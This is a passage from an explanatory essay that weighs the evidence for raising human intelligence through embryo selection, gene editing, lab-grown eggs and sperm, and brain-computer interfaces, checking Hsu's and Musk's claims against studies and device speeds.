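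Companies can make the same gain sound larger. Nucleus Genomics offers predictions about intelligence along with screening for some 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reported that the company projected a 14.3-point difference among ten embryos. This is probably the gap between the highest and the lowest, in which case the gain over picking at random would be half as large, or about 7 points. Gusev notes that parents don't face a choice between the top and bottom embryos, since none would deliberately pick the lowest.

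In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that the evidence did not support the accuracy, safety or clinical value of screening embryos with polygenic scores (reported by Porneso). Herasight's paper four months later addressed part of the concern about accuracy. Nobody has yet followed a group of children selected this way to adulthood. Live Science (2026) reports that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score should be before clinics use it, and that little compels companies to disclose which studies their services rely on.

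### Ancestry, environment and side effects

Most of the people whose DNA went into these scores have European ancestry, and the scores are less accurate for everyone else. Many of the variants in a score have no effect themselves, but people tend to inherit them together with a nearby variant that does. These pairings differ between populations, so a variant that helps prediction in Norway may add little in Nigeria.

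In a sample of American children, Herasight found that the score's effect was 89 percent as large in Hispanic children as in children of European ancestry, 66 percent as large in African American children and 59 percent as large in East Asian children. At those rates, an average gain of 7.3 points would shrink to about 4.8 for African American parents and 4.3 for East Asian parents. The East Asian estimate is shaky because the sample had only 136 East Asian children. The result for South Asian children, 88 percent, is based on just 42 children, so the true figure could be very different.

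How well a genetic score predicts also depends on the society in which researchers collected the data. Porneso imagines a score built from the variants associated with educational achievement among sixteenth-century women, which would predict nothing about women today. In present-day America, Herasight found no sign that its score's effect depended on parents' education, family income or conflict at home. Gusev cites studies elsewhere that found genes explained less of the variation in schooling among better-off people. He suspects that struggling children in good schools get help to catch up. If so, improving schools would make the scores less predictive.

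Selecting on one trait can change others because the same variant often affects several, which geneticists call pleiotropy. Gusev lists small positive genetic correlations between IQ and both autism (0.21) and anorexia (0.06), and negative ones with conscientiousness (−0.25) and agreeableness (−0.10). He calculates that choosing the best of ten embryos for educational attainment would multiply the risk of bipolar disorder by about 1.4. Herasight tested 20 psychological traits and found mostly favorable results, including fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder and no increase in autistic traits. However, the children studied were nine and ten years old, and bipolar disorder and anorexia usually appear later. The study also compared children from different families, so its results could reflect differences between families that sibling tests are meant to remove.

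In UK Biobank, genetic variants that raise cognitive ability in the people who carry them tend to go with lower ability in children whose parents carry them but don't pass them on. The correlation is −0.59, and it has no good explanation so far. Biobank volunteers are healthier and better educated than average, which can distort such figures, but researchers who simulated strong distortion of this kind got a correlation of only −0.26. Gusev doubts that the variants really work in opposite directions in parents and children, and suspects some unknown confounding in the scores.

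### The million-genome forecast

Hsu expected much better prediction than this by now. In his 2014 lecture notes, he estimated that a sample of about a million people would allow a genetic score to explain 60 or 70 percent of the variation in cognitive ability, enough to predict a person's IQ to within about 8 points. He thought this might happen within a decade. Parents choosing among ten embryos could then raise their child's IQ by about 15 points.

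Twelve years later, the best published genetic score explains 16 percent of the variation on a short test, or 27 percent after correcting for the test's noise. The gain from choosing among ten embryos is at most half of what Hsu predicted. Hsu could fairly reply that nobody has run the experiment, because his million genomes with good test scores attached still don't exist. A study of educational attainment passed a million participants in 2018, but years of schooling are a poor substitute for a test of ability. Herasight's main sample of people who had taken the reasoning test was only about 182,000.

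Hsu's forecast did better for height, which is easy to measure. He estimated that about 10,000 variants affect it. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) refers to a score based on roughly 12,000 locations associated with height. The score's spread of about 4 centimetres implies that it explains over a third of the variation, which is a success for the approach but still well short of 60 percent.

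More data may not close the gap for intelligence. No genetic score can explain more of the variation in a population than heritability, the share that comes from genetic differences, and estimates of heritability vary widely. Twin studies suggest 50 to 80 percent. Studies that read the whole genome, including fairly rare variants, suggest 33 to 40 percent for cognitive ability. Gusev's 14 percent is based on siblings and common variants and isn't corrected for test noise. If the whole-genome studies are right, choosing among ten embryos with even a perfect score would add only about 10 IQ points, and Hsu's 60 or 70 percent is out of reach at any sample size.

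### Where the IQ of 1,000 comes from

Hsu's larger claim is about a person who has the favourable version of every variant, so it doesn't depend on choosing among a couple's embryos.

Suppose that N variants affect intelligence, that each has the same small effect, and that the effects simply add up. The number of favourable variants a person has is then like the number of heads in N coin tosses, with a standard deviation (SD) of roughly √N. With 10,000 variants, one SD is about 100 variants. If von Neumann was at +6 SD, as Hsu guesses, he had about 600 more favourable variants than average. That would still leave thousands of unfavourable variants to replace, enough for something like 100 SD, or 1,500 IQ points at 15 points per SD.

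According to Hsu, no such person has ever been born because random breeding would practically never produce one, for the same reason that nobody tosses 10,000 heads in a row.

For simplicity, Hsu left out how common the harmful versions are, and it makes a large difference. Call that frequency q. Everyone has two copies of each variant, so the average person carries 2Nq harmful copies, and this number has an SD of √(2Nq(1−q)). The room for improvement, in SDs, is the first divided by the second:

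**room = 2Nq / √(2Nq(1−q)) = √(2Nq/(1−q))**

If the harmful versions are rare, the average person already has the better version nearly everywhere and there is less to fix.

These SDs also need converting. They measure the genetic part of intelligence only, and one genetic SD is worth 15 × √(heritability) IQ points. That is 10.6 points if heritability is 50 percent and 13.4 if it is 80 percent. For 10,000 variants:

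| Frequency of harmful version | Harmful copies in an average person | Room (genetic SDs) | IQ points at 50% heritability | IQ points at 80% heritability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 141 | 1,500 | 1,900 |
| 0.2 | 4,000 | 71 | 750 | 950 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 47 | 500 | 630 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 14 | 150 | 190 |

An IQ of 1,000 needs 900 points above the mean. Hsu's own notes say that the variants are mostly harmful and fairly rare, with frequencies of about 0.1 to 0.2, so only the most favourable corner of his range gets there. His worked example is less generous still. In it, an average person carries 1,000 harmful variants and a person at +3 SD carries 900. That makes one SD about 33 variants, and the average person is then only about 30 SD below the maximum. (His example counts one copy per variant where the table counts two.)

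Other simplifications also make the estimate too high. Real effects are unequal, so a few variants account for much of the spread and the many weak ones add little room for gains. If effect sizes followed an exponential curve, a common model for this pattern, the 47 SD at a frequency of 0.1 would fall to 33. The figure of 10,000 variants is also uncertain, and a quarter as many would halve the potential gain. Hsu got the figure by counting genetic differences among a few thousand people, and he admits that the statistical noise was somewhat larger than the signal. He treats the result mainly as an upper limit.

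Even so, human intelligence does not appear to be near its limit. The bottom row of the table is still far above the 90 points Hsu guesses for von Neumann, and only several pessimistic assumptions combined would bring it down to that level. If genetic effects keep adding up, intelligence could rise well above that of every historical genius, whether the available gain is 150 points or 1,500.

### Whether the effects keep adding up

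The best evidence that genetics might raise human intelligence by many standard deviations (SDs) comes from maize breeding. Since the end of the nineteenth century, researchers have bred maize for high or low oil content, and after more than 100 generations the two lines differ by 32 times the original SD. Hsu quotes the population geneticist James Crow, who noted that the variation available for selection showed no sign of running out. Selection can therefore move a trait dozens of SDs from where it started.

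But breeders reached that result one generation at a time. Every plant they used had first grown up and proved able to reproduce, so gene combinations that didn't work were weeded out. New mutations also had a century to arise. Hsu's hypothetical person would get the whole change at once, in a trait far more complicated than oil content. Gusev adds that farmers can control the environment, and that livestock breeders choose a few sires from a huge population instead of a few embryos from one couple. Breeders also accept harm that no parent would, such as the brittle bones to which hens that lay an egg almost every day are prone.

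Adding up the effects of individual variants works well for predicting differences between existing people. Hsu's explanation is that variants may interact in complicated ways, but if each harmful version is rare, any particular pair seldom occurs in the same person, so the interactions hardly show in the statistics. The statistics therefore provide very little evidence about interactions. Everyone ever measured carries hundreds or thousands of these harmful variants, and nobody knows what one of them does in a genome without the others.

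Hsu's defenders point out that the favourable version of each variant is usually the common one, which most people already carry without harm, so the perfect genome would be a new combination of familiar variants. That is reassuring for a change of a few SDs, since people at +3 or +4 SD exist and are mostly healthy. There is no evidence about a change of 30 SD, and the embryo might not even develop. Visscher and colleagues warn of this risk for large changes in any trait. They also point out that natural selection often favours the middle of a range, in which case a genome edited to an extreme would be less fit, possibly by a lot.

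### Editing many variants at once

Embryo selection can only choose among the embryos two parents produce. According to Visscher and colleagues, changing a trait by one SD would take tens of thousands of embryos per couple. The formula above gives about 17,000 for IQ with Herasight's uncorrected effect. Gene editing doesn't have this limit because it changes the DNA directly.

Visscher and colleagues modelled the effect of editing up to ten variants per disease in an embryo. In their model, the lifetime risk of coronary artery disease fell from 6 percent to 0.1 percent, type 2 diabetes from 10 percent to 0.2 percent, and Alzheimer's disease from 5 percent to under 0.6 percent. The risk of depression fell less, from 15 percent to 9 percent. Editing five places in the genome lowered LDL cholesterol by about five standard deviations. They think it may be technically possible to edit tens or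 hundreds of disease variants in about 30 years.

The cholesterol study did not model intelligence, which is a much less promising target. Cholesterol responds so strongly to editing because a few protective variants have large effects and almost nobody has them. No such variants are known for high intelligence. In Hsu's model, with harmful versions at a frequency of 0.1 and heritability of 50 percent, correcting one harmful copy adds about a quarter of an IQ point. Ten corrections would add 2.5 points, less than parents can get by choosing among ten embryos today. A hundred would add 25. Reaching von Neumann's supposed level from the average would take about 360 edits, all of them correct. Editing the variants with the largest effects first would reduce the number of edits needed, but it would still be large.

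Identifying the variants that cause a trait, which editing requires, is harder than predicting the trait. A marker near the causal variant is good enough for ranking embryos, because the embryo inherits both, but editing the marker alone has either no effect or an unintended one. Porneso notes that almost all the variants in the scores used to rank embryos lie in stretches of DNA with no known function, and Visscher and colleagues agree that geneticists know very few causal variants for common diseases with certainty. In their model, if two of ten supposed causal variants for a measurable trait are wrong, a fifth of the benefit disappears. The loss was greater for heart disease when the two strongest variants were the mistaken ones, with the predicted reduction in risk falling from 32-fold to about 9.5-fold.

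Editing tools also cut DNA in the wrong places. Visscher and colleagues found that if the chance of an unintended edit reached 20 percent and such edits were even mildly harmful, people with many edits would be noticeably less healthy or fertile. Carmi, Greely and Mitchell replied in *Nature* with *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), arguing that the risks are considerable and the benefits uncertain. The two groups partly agree, since Visscher and colleagues call their own subject speculative and say that editing on this scale is not currently feasible.

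An experiment at Columbia University shows how far away editing embryos for higher intelligence is. Dieter Egli's team tried base editing, which is more precise than ordinary CRISPR, on single-cell human embryos. CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA and relies on the cell to repair the break, while base editing cuts one strand and swaps a single letter. The team targeted two well-studied genes, one involved in cholesterol and the other in fetal haemoglobin, and did not intend any of the embryos for pregnancy.

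The preprint came out in June 2026. According to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*, the embryos had no large deletions and few small unwanted changes. But most were mosaics, meaning that some cells had a different genome from others, so an edited child might have the change in the liver but not in the brain. The team thought that preventing this would require editing within five to 12 hours of fertilisation. Embryos also survived only when the researchers delivered the editor as a protein, and stopped developing when they used RNA.

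Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* describes a study published in *Nature* in September. Some of the experiments succeeded in every embryo, and the embryos appeared to develop normally for six or seven days. Other experiments produced unpredictable changes, and Egli concluded that the method is not safe for patients. These experiments made only one or two edits at a time. Even if each edit had a 99 percent chance of working as intended, the chance that all 360 edits in a set would work is only about 3 percent.

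The geneticist Alexis Komor, who was not involved in the work, told Scientific American that it was a gateway to enhancement. Egli disagreed and said the toxicity his team found can't be justified without a medical need. One of the experiment's funders was Genomic Prediction, an embryo-screening company that Hsu co-founded.

### Lab-grown eggs and sperm

Another route is to select from many more embryos. In vitro gametogenesis (IVG) would turn ordinary body cells, such as skin cells, into eggs or sperm, so a couple could have hundreds of embryos instead of ten. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* reports that Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight considers IVG a priority for the field, because even an accurate score gains little when there are few embryos to choose from. The gain would grow much more slowly than the number of embryos. Going from ten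 embryos to 100 raises it from 7.3 points to 11.9, and going to 1,000 adds only another 3.5.

Repeating embryo selection would raise intelligence more than doing it once. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory could pick the best embryo, grow eggs or sperm from its cells, combine them with those from another selected embryo, and choose again. This would fit several generations of breeding into a few years, without anyone being born in between. If each round chose one embryo in ten and added 7.3 IQ points, five rounds would add about 36 points and ten would add 73, close to von Neumann's supposed advantage over the average person.

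Those estimates are too optimistic because the score would become less accurate with each round. Selection uses up the variation that the score can detect, and each new mixing of DNA separates some markers from the causal variants they stood for. Errors in the score also accumulate, so if it slightly favours a variant that causes anorexia, five rounds of selection favour that variant five times. Cells grown for a long time in a dish also pick up new mutations, and no one would have observed a living person from any of the intermediate generations.

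To avoid inbreeding, every round has to combine unrelated lines, so five rounds need 32 founders. Each founder contributes about 3 percent of the final child's DNA, less than a great-great-grandparent usually does, so couples who want a child of their own may not want to use this method.

Still, iterated selection is the most plausible route to a large increase in intelligence. It doesn't require gene editing or knowing which variants are causal, but it needs safe human eggs and sperm grown from body cells, which no clinic can offer, and a genetic score that stays accurate for people unlike anyone in the data used to build it.

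### Editing adults

All these methods produce babies, who take two decades to grow up. Editing genes in adult brains would avoid that delay and benefit people already alive, which is why some enthusiasts started there. *'Superbabies' Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (Alexander and Swetlitz, 2025) reports that the founders of Bootstrap Bio, a Californian company, first worked on adult editing and then moved to reproductive cells.

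An embryo can be edited while it is a single cell, but editing an adult brain would mean making the same hundreds of changes in a large share of its about 86 billion neurons. Many of the variants probably matter most while the brain is forming, so changing them in adulthood might achieve nothing. Nobody knows how many still have an effect in adults, because polygenic scores are based only on the slightly better test results of people born with the variants.

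### The companies in late 2026

Undark (2026) listed three start-ups that had shown interest in editing embryos for pregnancy: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. The first two have closed. A news item republished by the Center for Genetics and Society reports that Bootstrap Bio stopped work in late 2025, and attributes both closures to money problems and internal conflict. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie said the founders had fallen out.

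Tie then started Origin Genomics in New York. Its launch statement limits the company to correcting severe inherited diseases, under the supervision of an independent ethics board. In September 2026 it was still testing its technique on cells in the laboratory, according to *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026). Correcting one faulty gene that causes a known disease is far easier than improving intelligence, because doctors know which DNA letter is wrong and what the right one does. Bootstrap Bio, which had talked about enhancing traits as well as preventing disease, no longer exists.

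## How much a link to the brain could carry

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or both. It appeals to supporters of hybrids largely because it could work in an adult within weeks of surgery, whereas a genetically edited child would take years to grow up. Surgeons have already implanted BCIs in dozens of paralysed people, and the best users now move a cursor about as fast as other people move a mouse. An implanted hybrid would need a much faster link and a brain that could use the extra information.

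### From firing neurons to a command

Elon Musk's company Neuralink makes the best-known implant, the N1. It has over 1,000 electrodes on threads finer than a human hair, which a surgical robot places within microns of the chosen neurons, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. Implants usually go in the motor cortex, which controls voluntary movement. A spinal injury cuts this area off from the muscles, but its neurons still fire when the person tries to move. An implant turns that firing into a command in roughly five steps.

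1. Each electrode measures the voltage around it, which jumps for about a millisecond when a nearby neuron fires.
2. A chip filters out noise and counts the jumps on each electrode in short windows of, say, 20 milliseconds.
3. During calibration, the user tries to make movements shown on a screen, and software works out which pattern of counts goes with which movement. The resulting formula is the decoder.
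4. In normal use, the decoder converts each new set of counts into a cursor speed and direction, or into a probability for each key on a keyboard. Typing systems often add a language model, which picks the likeliest sentence from uncertain letters.
5. The user watches the result and corrects it, as anyone does with a mouse.

Suppose a neuron fires 20 times a second at rest, 35 times when the user tries to move right and 5 times when the user tries to move left. A rate of 30 then suggests a rightward movement at two-thirds of full speed. But at that rate the neuron produces less than one spike per window on average, so the decoder has to combine signals from many electrodes.

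Single neurons in the motor cortex carry information about many body parts, and each finger doesn't have its own separate patch. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano calls the area "a blurry map of the body" in The Transmitter's *Single neuron recordings zoom into blurry map of human motor cortex*. This overlap makes decoding harder, but it also lets a small implant pick up many kinds of movement.

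### Reading a thought and writing one in

Calibration works for movement because researchers know which movement the user is attempting. When they ask the user to move right, they can label the resulting signals "right". Nobody can label a half-formed idea about a proof in this way, and nobody knows in what form the brain holds such an idea.

Speech decoders come closest to reading thoughts, but most of them decode attempts to move the mouth and tongue. In 2025 a team at Stanford also decoded sentences that people only imagined saying, with up to 74 percent accuracy. To avoid picking up private thoughts, the team tested a safeguard that kept the decoder off until the user imagined a password.

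Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* why such a safeguard matters for speed as well as privacy. A word can be active in the brain because someone is about to say it, is reading it silently or has just decided against saying it. A decoder that reads more brain activity finds more candidate words, and the user still has to confirm which to send. Better prediction reduces the number of confirmations, but those that remain take time.

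Writing information into the brain is less advanced than reading it out. A current from an electrode makes the neurons around it fire together, unlike their normal activity. When the current is applied to the visual cortex, the person sees a spot of light. Neuralink plans an implant called Blindsight for people who are completely blind, and Musk expects its first images to be as coarse as early Atari graphics, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience*.

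Zheng and Meister report in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that after decades of work on retinal implants, every patient was still legally blind and the main companies had closed. But in a 2025 trial of PRIMA, a light-sensitive chip that sits under the retina, 26 of the 32 people tested after a year could read noticeably smaller letters on an eye chart than before. The chip stimulates surviving cells in the retina, and the brain processes the signals much as it would normal sight.

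Knowledge has no such ready-made pathway. To write a theorem into someone's brain, an engineer would need to know how that brain stores mathematics and which connections to change. Jiang leaves that question open and looks at physical skills instead. Copying a pianist's brain activity into a beginner would work only if the beginner had matching hands, muscle control and habits of correcting mistakes. Stimulation might speed up practice, but Jiang sees no way for it to replace practice.

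### What a bit per second means

The information transfer rate is the useful information that a channel carries each second, after allowing for errors. Claude Shannon's formula, as *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* gives it, is:

**R = [U(X) − U(X|Y)] / t**

The rate at which a link carries information is the uncertainty about the message before it arrives, U(X), minus the uncertainty left afterwards, U(X|Y), divided by the time taken, t. Suppose a keyboard has 32 keys, all equally likely. Each press carries five bits because 2⁵ = 32, so two presses a second carry 10 bits per second. If one press in ten comes out as a random wrong key, almost one bit of uncertainty remains about each press, and the rate falls to about 8.1 bits per second.

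The measured capacity of a brain link depends heavily on what counts as a message. Letters in English are often predictable from the ones before them, as the "t" is after "elephan". Zheng and Meister put the information in ordinary English at about one bit per letter. Two key presses a second therefore carry 10 bits per second if the letters are random but only 2 if they spell English. Companies usually publish the higher figure, which treats the letters as random.

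### How fast present devices are

Neuralink measures speed with a game in which the user clicks on a target square in a grid. The score is based on correct clicks minus wrong ones, and each click counts for more on a larger grid. On a grid of 900 squares, one correct click a second scores 9.8 bits per second. In January 2026 the company reported that several participants had exceeded its figure of 8 to 10 bits per second for people using a mouse. One of them, Nick, passed 10 bits per second in his first week, according to Tesla North.

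That improves on a 2017 study in which three paralysed volunteers managed between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Musk predicted in the same article that Neuralink would reach 100 or even 1,000 bits per second. At the pace of the past nine years, the rate would reach 100 in the late 2040s, but only if people can click faster with an implant than anyone does with a mouse.

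The mouse figure also comes from Neuralink. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, which used a different task and formula, gives averages of 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for a mouse. Brainfingers, which needs no surgery, reached less than 0.5.

*Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude et al., 2026) describes a test in BrainGate, a long-running academic trial, in which two paralysed people attempted the finger movements of ordinary touch-typing. The decoder needed as few as 30 sentences for calibration. One participant reached a top speed of 110 characters, or 22 words, per minute, and with help from a language model only 1.6 percent of the words were wrong. The other reached 47 characters per minute with 81 percent accuracy, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *An experimental brain implant allows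 people with paralysis to type their thoughts*.

At one bit per letter, typing 110 characters per minute carries 1.8 bits per second. Most of the gap between this and the much higher figure for Neuralink's cursor comes from how the bits are counted. The participants chose among 30 finger movements, and if all 30 were treated as equally likely, the same typing would carry about 9 bits per second.

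Decoding speech is faster. The Stanford decoder that Zheng and Meister cite reached 62 words per minute in 2023, although it got about one word in four wrong with a large vocabulary. A year later, a team at the University of California, Davis, reported about 97 percent accuracy for a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body. He used the system for everyday conversation at roughly 32 words per minute. Neuralink is aiming for 140 words per minute in its own speech trial.

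Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports the highest figure, over 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, for the company's Connexus implant. Researchers played sequences of tones to sheep and used activity in the animals' auditory cortex to identify the tones, so the experiment didn't involve anyone trying to communicate. In one demonstration, five tones represented each letter, and text passed through a sheep's brain about as fast as a skilled reader reads.

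This shows that the hardware can record a lot of information, and the implant was still working ten months after surgery. But the tones came from a loudspeaker, whereas a person using the implant to write would have to think of the sentences first. In November 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Paradromics to begin a human trial in speech restoration, according to NR Times' *Brain implant device gets FDA approval* (2025).

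The table converts all the text speeds at one bit per letter and five letters per word.

| System | Task | Reported speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink cursor | clicking on squares in a grid | – | just over 10 |
| Neuralink typing | imagined finger movements | 40 words per minute | 3.3 |
| BrainGate typing | attempted finger movements | 22 words per minute | 1.8 |
| Stanford speech decoder, 2023 | attempted speech | 62 words per minute | 5.2 before errors |
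| Paradromics, in sheep | identifying tones the animal heard | – | over 200 |
| Fast typist, no implant | copying English text | 120 words per minute | 10 |
| Narrator, no implant | speaking at a comfortable pace | 160 words per minute | 13 |

No implant in the table lets a person produce text faster than a healthy person can speak.

### Trials and newer routes

On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the FDA had approved its first pivotal trial (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*; Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). A pivotal trial is meant to provide the main evidence for a marketing application. This one, called LINK, will test whether people with paralysis can use the implant to control digital devices, and people with ALS may be eligible. More than 30 people had received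 the implant by the time of the announcement. Silverman notes that the company did not say how many people would take part or how long the trial would last, and that the FDA has not approved the implant itself.

Threads in the brain can move, damage tissue or stop working, so other companies want to replace them. Merge Labs, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, launched in January 2026 as a research laboratory with $252 million and no product. Instead of electrodes, it plans to use ultrasound, which can reach deep into the brain, and molecules that connect with neurons. Some of its co-founders had worked on a Caltech experiment, published in 2023, that used ultrasound to detect which of up to eight directions a monkey intended to move in. The method measured blood flow, which lags behind the neurons' activity by a second or more. The molecules might give a faster signal,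 but they would first have to reach the right cells safely, perhaps through gene therapy.

Subsense, the pre-clinical start-up that Kurzweil advises, wants to send nanoparticles into the brain through the nose. The particles would convert between the brain's electrical activity and signals that a wearable device could send and receive. This would avoid surgery, but the particles have to reach the right places, stay there long enough to be useful, and do no harm.

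Science Corporation, founded by Neuralink's former president Max Hodak, is developing a device that holds living neurons, which extend fibres into the brain and form ordinary synapses with the cells there. One grafted neuron can make thousands of connections, far more than an electrode, and surgeons don't have to push anything through the tissue. In the company's tests, mice learned to respond when light activated the grafted cells. The company would still have to prevent the patient's immune system from attacking the graft, and it can't choose exactly which cells the new fibres connect to.

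### Whether slow communication is the bottleneck

All these companies could succeed without making anyone more intelligent. Musk's case for hybrids also depends on communication being what holds people back. "You just can’t communicate through your fingers", he said in 2018. "It’s just too slow." Most people have felt themselves thinking faster than they can type. Musk wants a faster link so that people can live in symbiosis with AI, partly as protection against it.

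Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, call that feeling "the Musk illusion". A fast typist copies 120 words per minute, or 10 letters per second, which is about 10 bits per second. If the fingers were the limit, people would do much better at tasks that don't need them, so Zheng and Meister looked at mental sports. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one champion memorised his in 5.5 seconds, which is 11.8 bits per second. The record for memorising a shuffled pack of cards is about 18 bits per second, and the record for binary digits is 5. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through his implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

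Ten bits per second is a rough figure. The paper's table gives 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. It lists speech at 39 and listening to English at 13, mainly because researchers disagree about how predictable words are. But even 50 would be only five times the fast typist's rate, and Musk hopes for a factor of 10 to 100 over present implants.

Most people could also enter text much faster by dictating it, without surgery. A Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers found an average typing speed of 51 words per minute, according to The New York Times (2024). Dictating at 160 words per minute is about three times as fast.

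Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, told The New York Times that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover after tripping. Counting them would give a vastly higher rate. Those signals matter for controlling a robotic body but don't help much with mathematics. Sauerbrei called the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

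In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle replies on behalf of the industry. He runs Paradromics, so he has a commercial interest in high data rates. He argues that an implant may have to record a great deal to recover a slow decision, just as a speed camera needs a sharp image to read the few characters on a number plate. He also argues that experience is richer than output, since nobody would swap the sight of the Grand Canyon for a description of it. Both points are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but neither suggests that people could think faster with one. Angle also accepts that, for a text conversation with a computer, present implants already carry about as much as ordinary typing.

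Neuralink's first user provides some support for the camera argument but also shows its limits. He set a personal record of 9.51 bits per second with only 15 percent of his electrodes working, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. More electrodes would make the signal more reliable, but he could already move a cursor at close to mouse speed without them.

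The best reply from supporters is that all these measurements come from people using their ordinary bodies, so people might form ideas faster than any test has detected. Jiang agrees that this is an open empirical question but doubts that thought is many times faster than the measurements suggest. Mammal brains vary several thousandfold in size, yet their main electrical rhythms run at similar speeds, perhaps because every brain has to keep time with muscles that work in much the same way. Conscious thought also seems to handle one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although considering them all at once would be an enormous advantage.

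Chess also shows that bits per second are a poor measure of the quality of thought. A player who spends 20 minutes choosing among 30 legal moves produces about five bits, or 0.004 bits per second. An implant that sent the move instantly would save only the time needed to move the piece by hand, about a second out of the 20 minutes.

### What the brain can take in

A link could also bring information into the brain. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom raised the main objection, that people already receive data quickly through their eyes and don't need a cable in the brain to do so. He put the retina's capacity at nearly 10 million bits per second, and Zheng and Meister's upper limit for the optic nerve is ten times higher. The visual cortex then does a great deal of processing to extract meaning from the signal. A reader takes in at most about 45 bits per second from a page, less than 0.001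 percent of even Bostrom's lower figure. A new cable would add data, without the visual system's processing, to a brain that already receives far more than it can absorb.

The objection is weaker against a link that delivers finished ideas in the brain's own code, because it would save the reader the work of understanding, which is the slow part. But something outside the brain would have to do that work and fit the result to one person's memories, and no one knows how to do this. An easier way to get some of the benefit is for an AI to choose and explain what appears on a screen.

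Suppose all these obstacles disappeared and the link were perfect. The gain would still depend on how much of a job consists of communication. If that share is p and the link makes it s times faster, then:

**overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)**

If p is 20 percent and the link is infinitely fast, the job takes 80 percent of its former time, so the person works 1.25 times faster.

| Share of the task spent communicating | Link 3 times faster | Link 10 times faster | Perfect link |
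|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 85% | 2.31 | 4.26 | 6.67 |

The last row uses Licklider's figure for the share of his "thinking" time he spent getting ready to think. This is the available figure most favorable to a brain link, and at that share a perfect link would be worth having. But Licklider did that preparation by hand, and computers have since taken over much of it without a link to the brain.

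The formula assumes that the task stays the same. But tools also affect what people attempt, as Engelbart argued with his example of the pencil and brick. A link that made every query effortless might encourage people to ask questions they wouldn't otherwise bother with. That effect could be large, and no formula predicts it. Because it would come from convenience, a good voice assistant should already produce some of it.

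### What enhancement would look like

IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability* quotes Musk as saying that implants will go beyond repair and end up "augmenting intelligence and senses and bandwidth dramatically". A fair test would take healthy adults who already have an implant and switch its connection to an AI on and off without telling them. Each person would work on unfamiliar problems under both conditions, and again with the same AI on an ordinary screen. If the implant enhances them, they should do better with it than with the screen on problems they haven't practised, and keep that advantage for months. Researchers would also have to look for losses elsewhere, such as in sleep, mood or memory.

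Nobody has published such a test. The people in the Neuralink and BrainGate trials are paralysed, so controlling a cursor as well as a healthy mouse user restores an ability they had lost. Brain surgery on a healthy person is hard to justify for a device no faster than a keyboard. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026), an essay on AI inside the body, also bases its favourable case on medically supervised devices rather than "speculative enhancement".

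The closest evidence concerns memory. In 2018 a team led by Robert Hampson at Wake Forest University recorded activity in the hippocampus, a brain area essential for memory, while people with epilepsy memorised images. Playing back patterns from successful trials improved their recall by about 35 percent. The patients had electrodes for medical reasons, and many had memory problems, so the result may not apply to healthy people.

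In 2022 researchers at Boston University passed weak alternating currents through the scalps of 150 volunteers aged 65 to 88, for 20 minutes on each of four days. The volunteers then remembered more words from a list, and the benefit lasted a month. Because they were healthy, the result counts as evidence of a small enhancement. But results from scalp stimulation are mixed overall, and recalling a few more words is a far smaller gain than surpassing von Neumann's intellect would require.

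### Linked brains

Hsu saw an early form of shared thought in experiments on animals. The best-known ones come from Miguel Nicolelis's laboratory at Duke University. In 2013 his team trained a rat to press the correct one of two levers when a light came on, and sent a simplified version of its brain activity as electrical pulses to a second rat that couldn't see the light. The second rat chose correctly up to about 70 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, so at that rate each trial carried about 0.12 bits.

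Two experiments followed in 2015. In one, three monkeys in separate rooms moved a virtual arm in three dimensions, each controlling two of the dimensions. The monkeys learned to coordinate, but a computer combined their brain signals, and no brain received anything directly from another. In the other experiment, the team stimulated and recorded from the connected brains of four rats, which together did as well as a single rat or better at simple classification tasks. The researchers had designed the tasks and decided what each pulse meant, so the rats were processing signals more than sharing ideas.

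People have done something similar without surgery. In 2019 a team at the University of Washington linked three people playing a simplified version of Tetris. Two of them could see the whole board and decided whether to turn the falling block. Sensors on their scalps picked up the decision, and a magnetic pulse made the third player see a flash of light for "turn". The groups were right 81 percent of the time, which works out at about 0.3 bits per decision, and the link was much slower than saying "turn" aloud.

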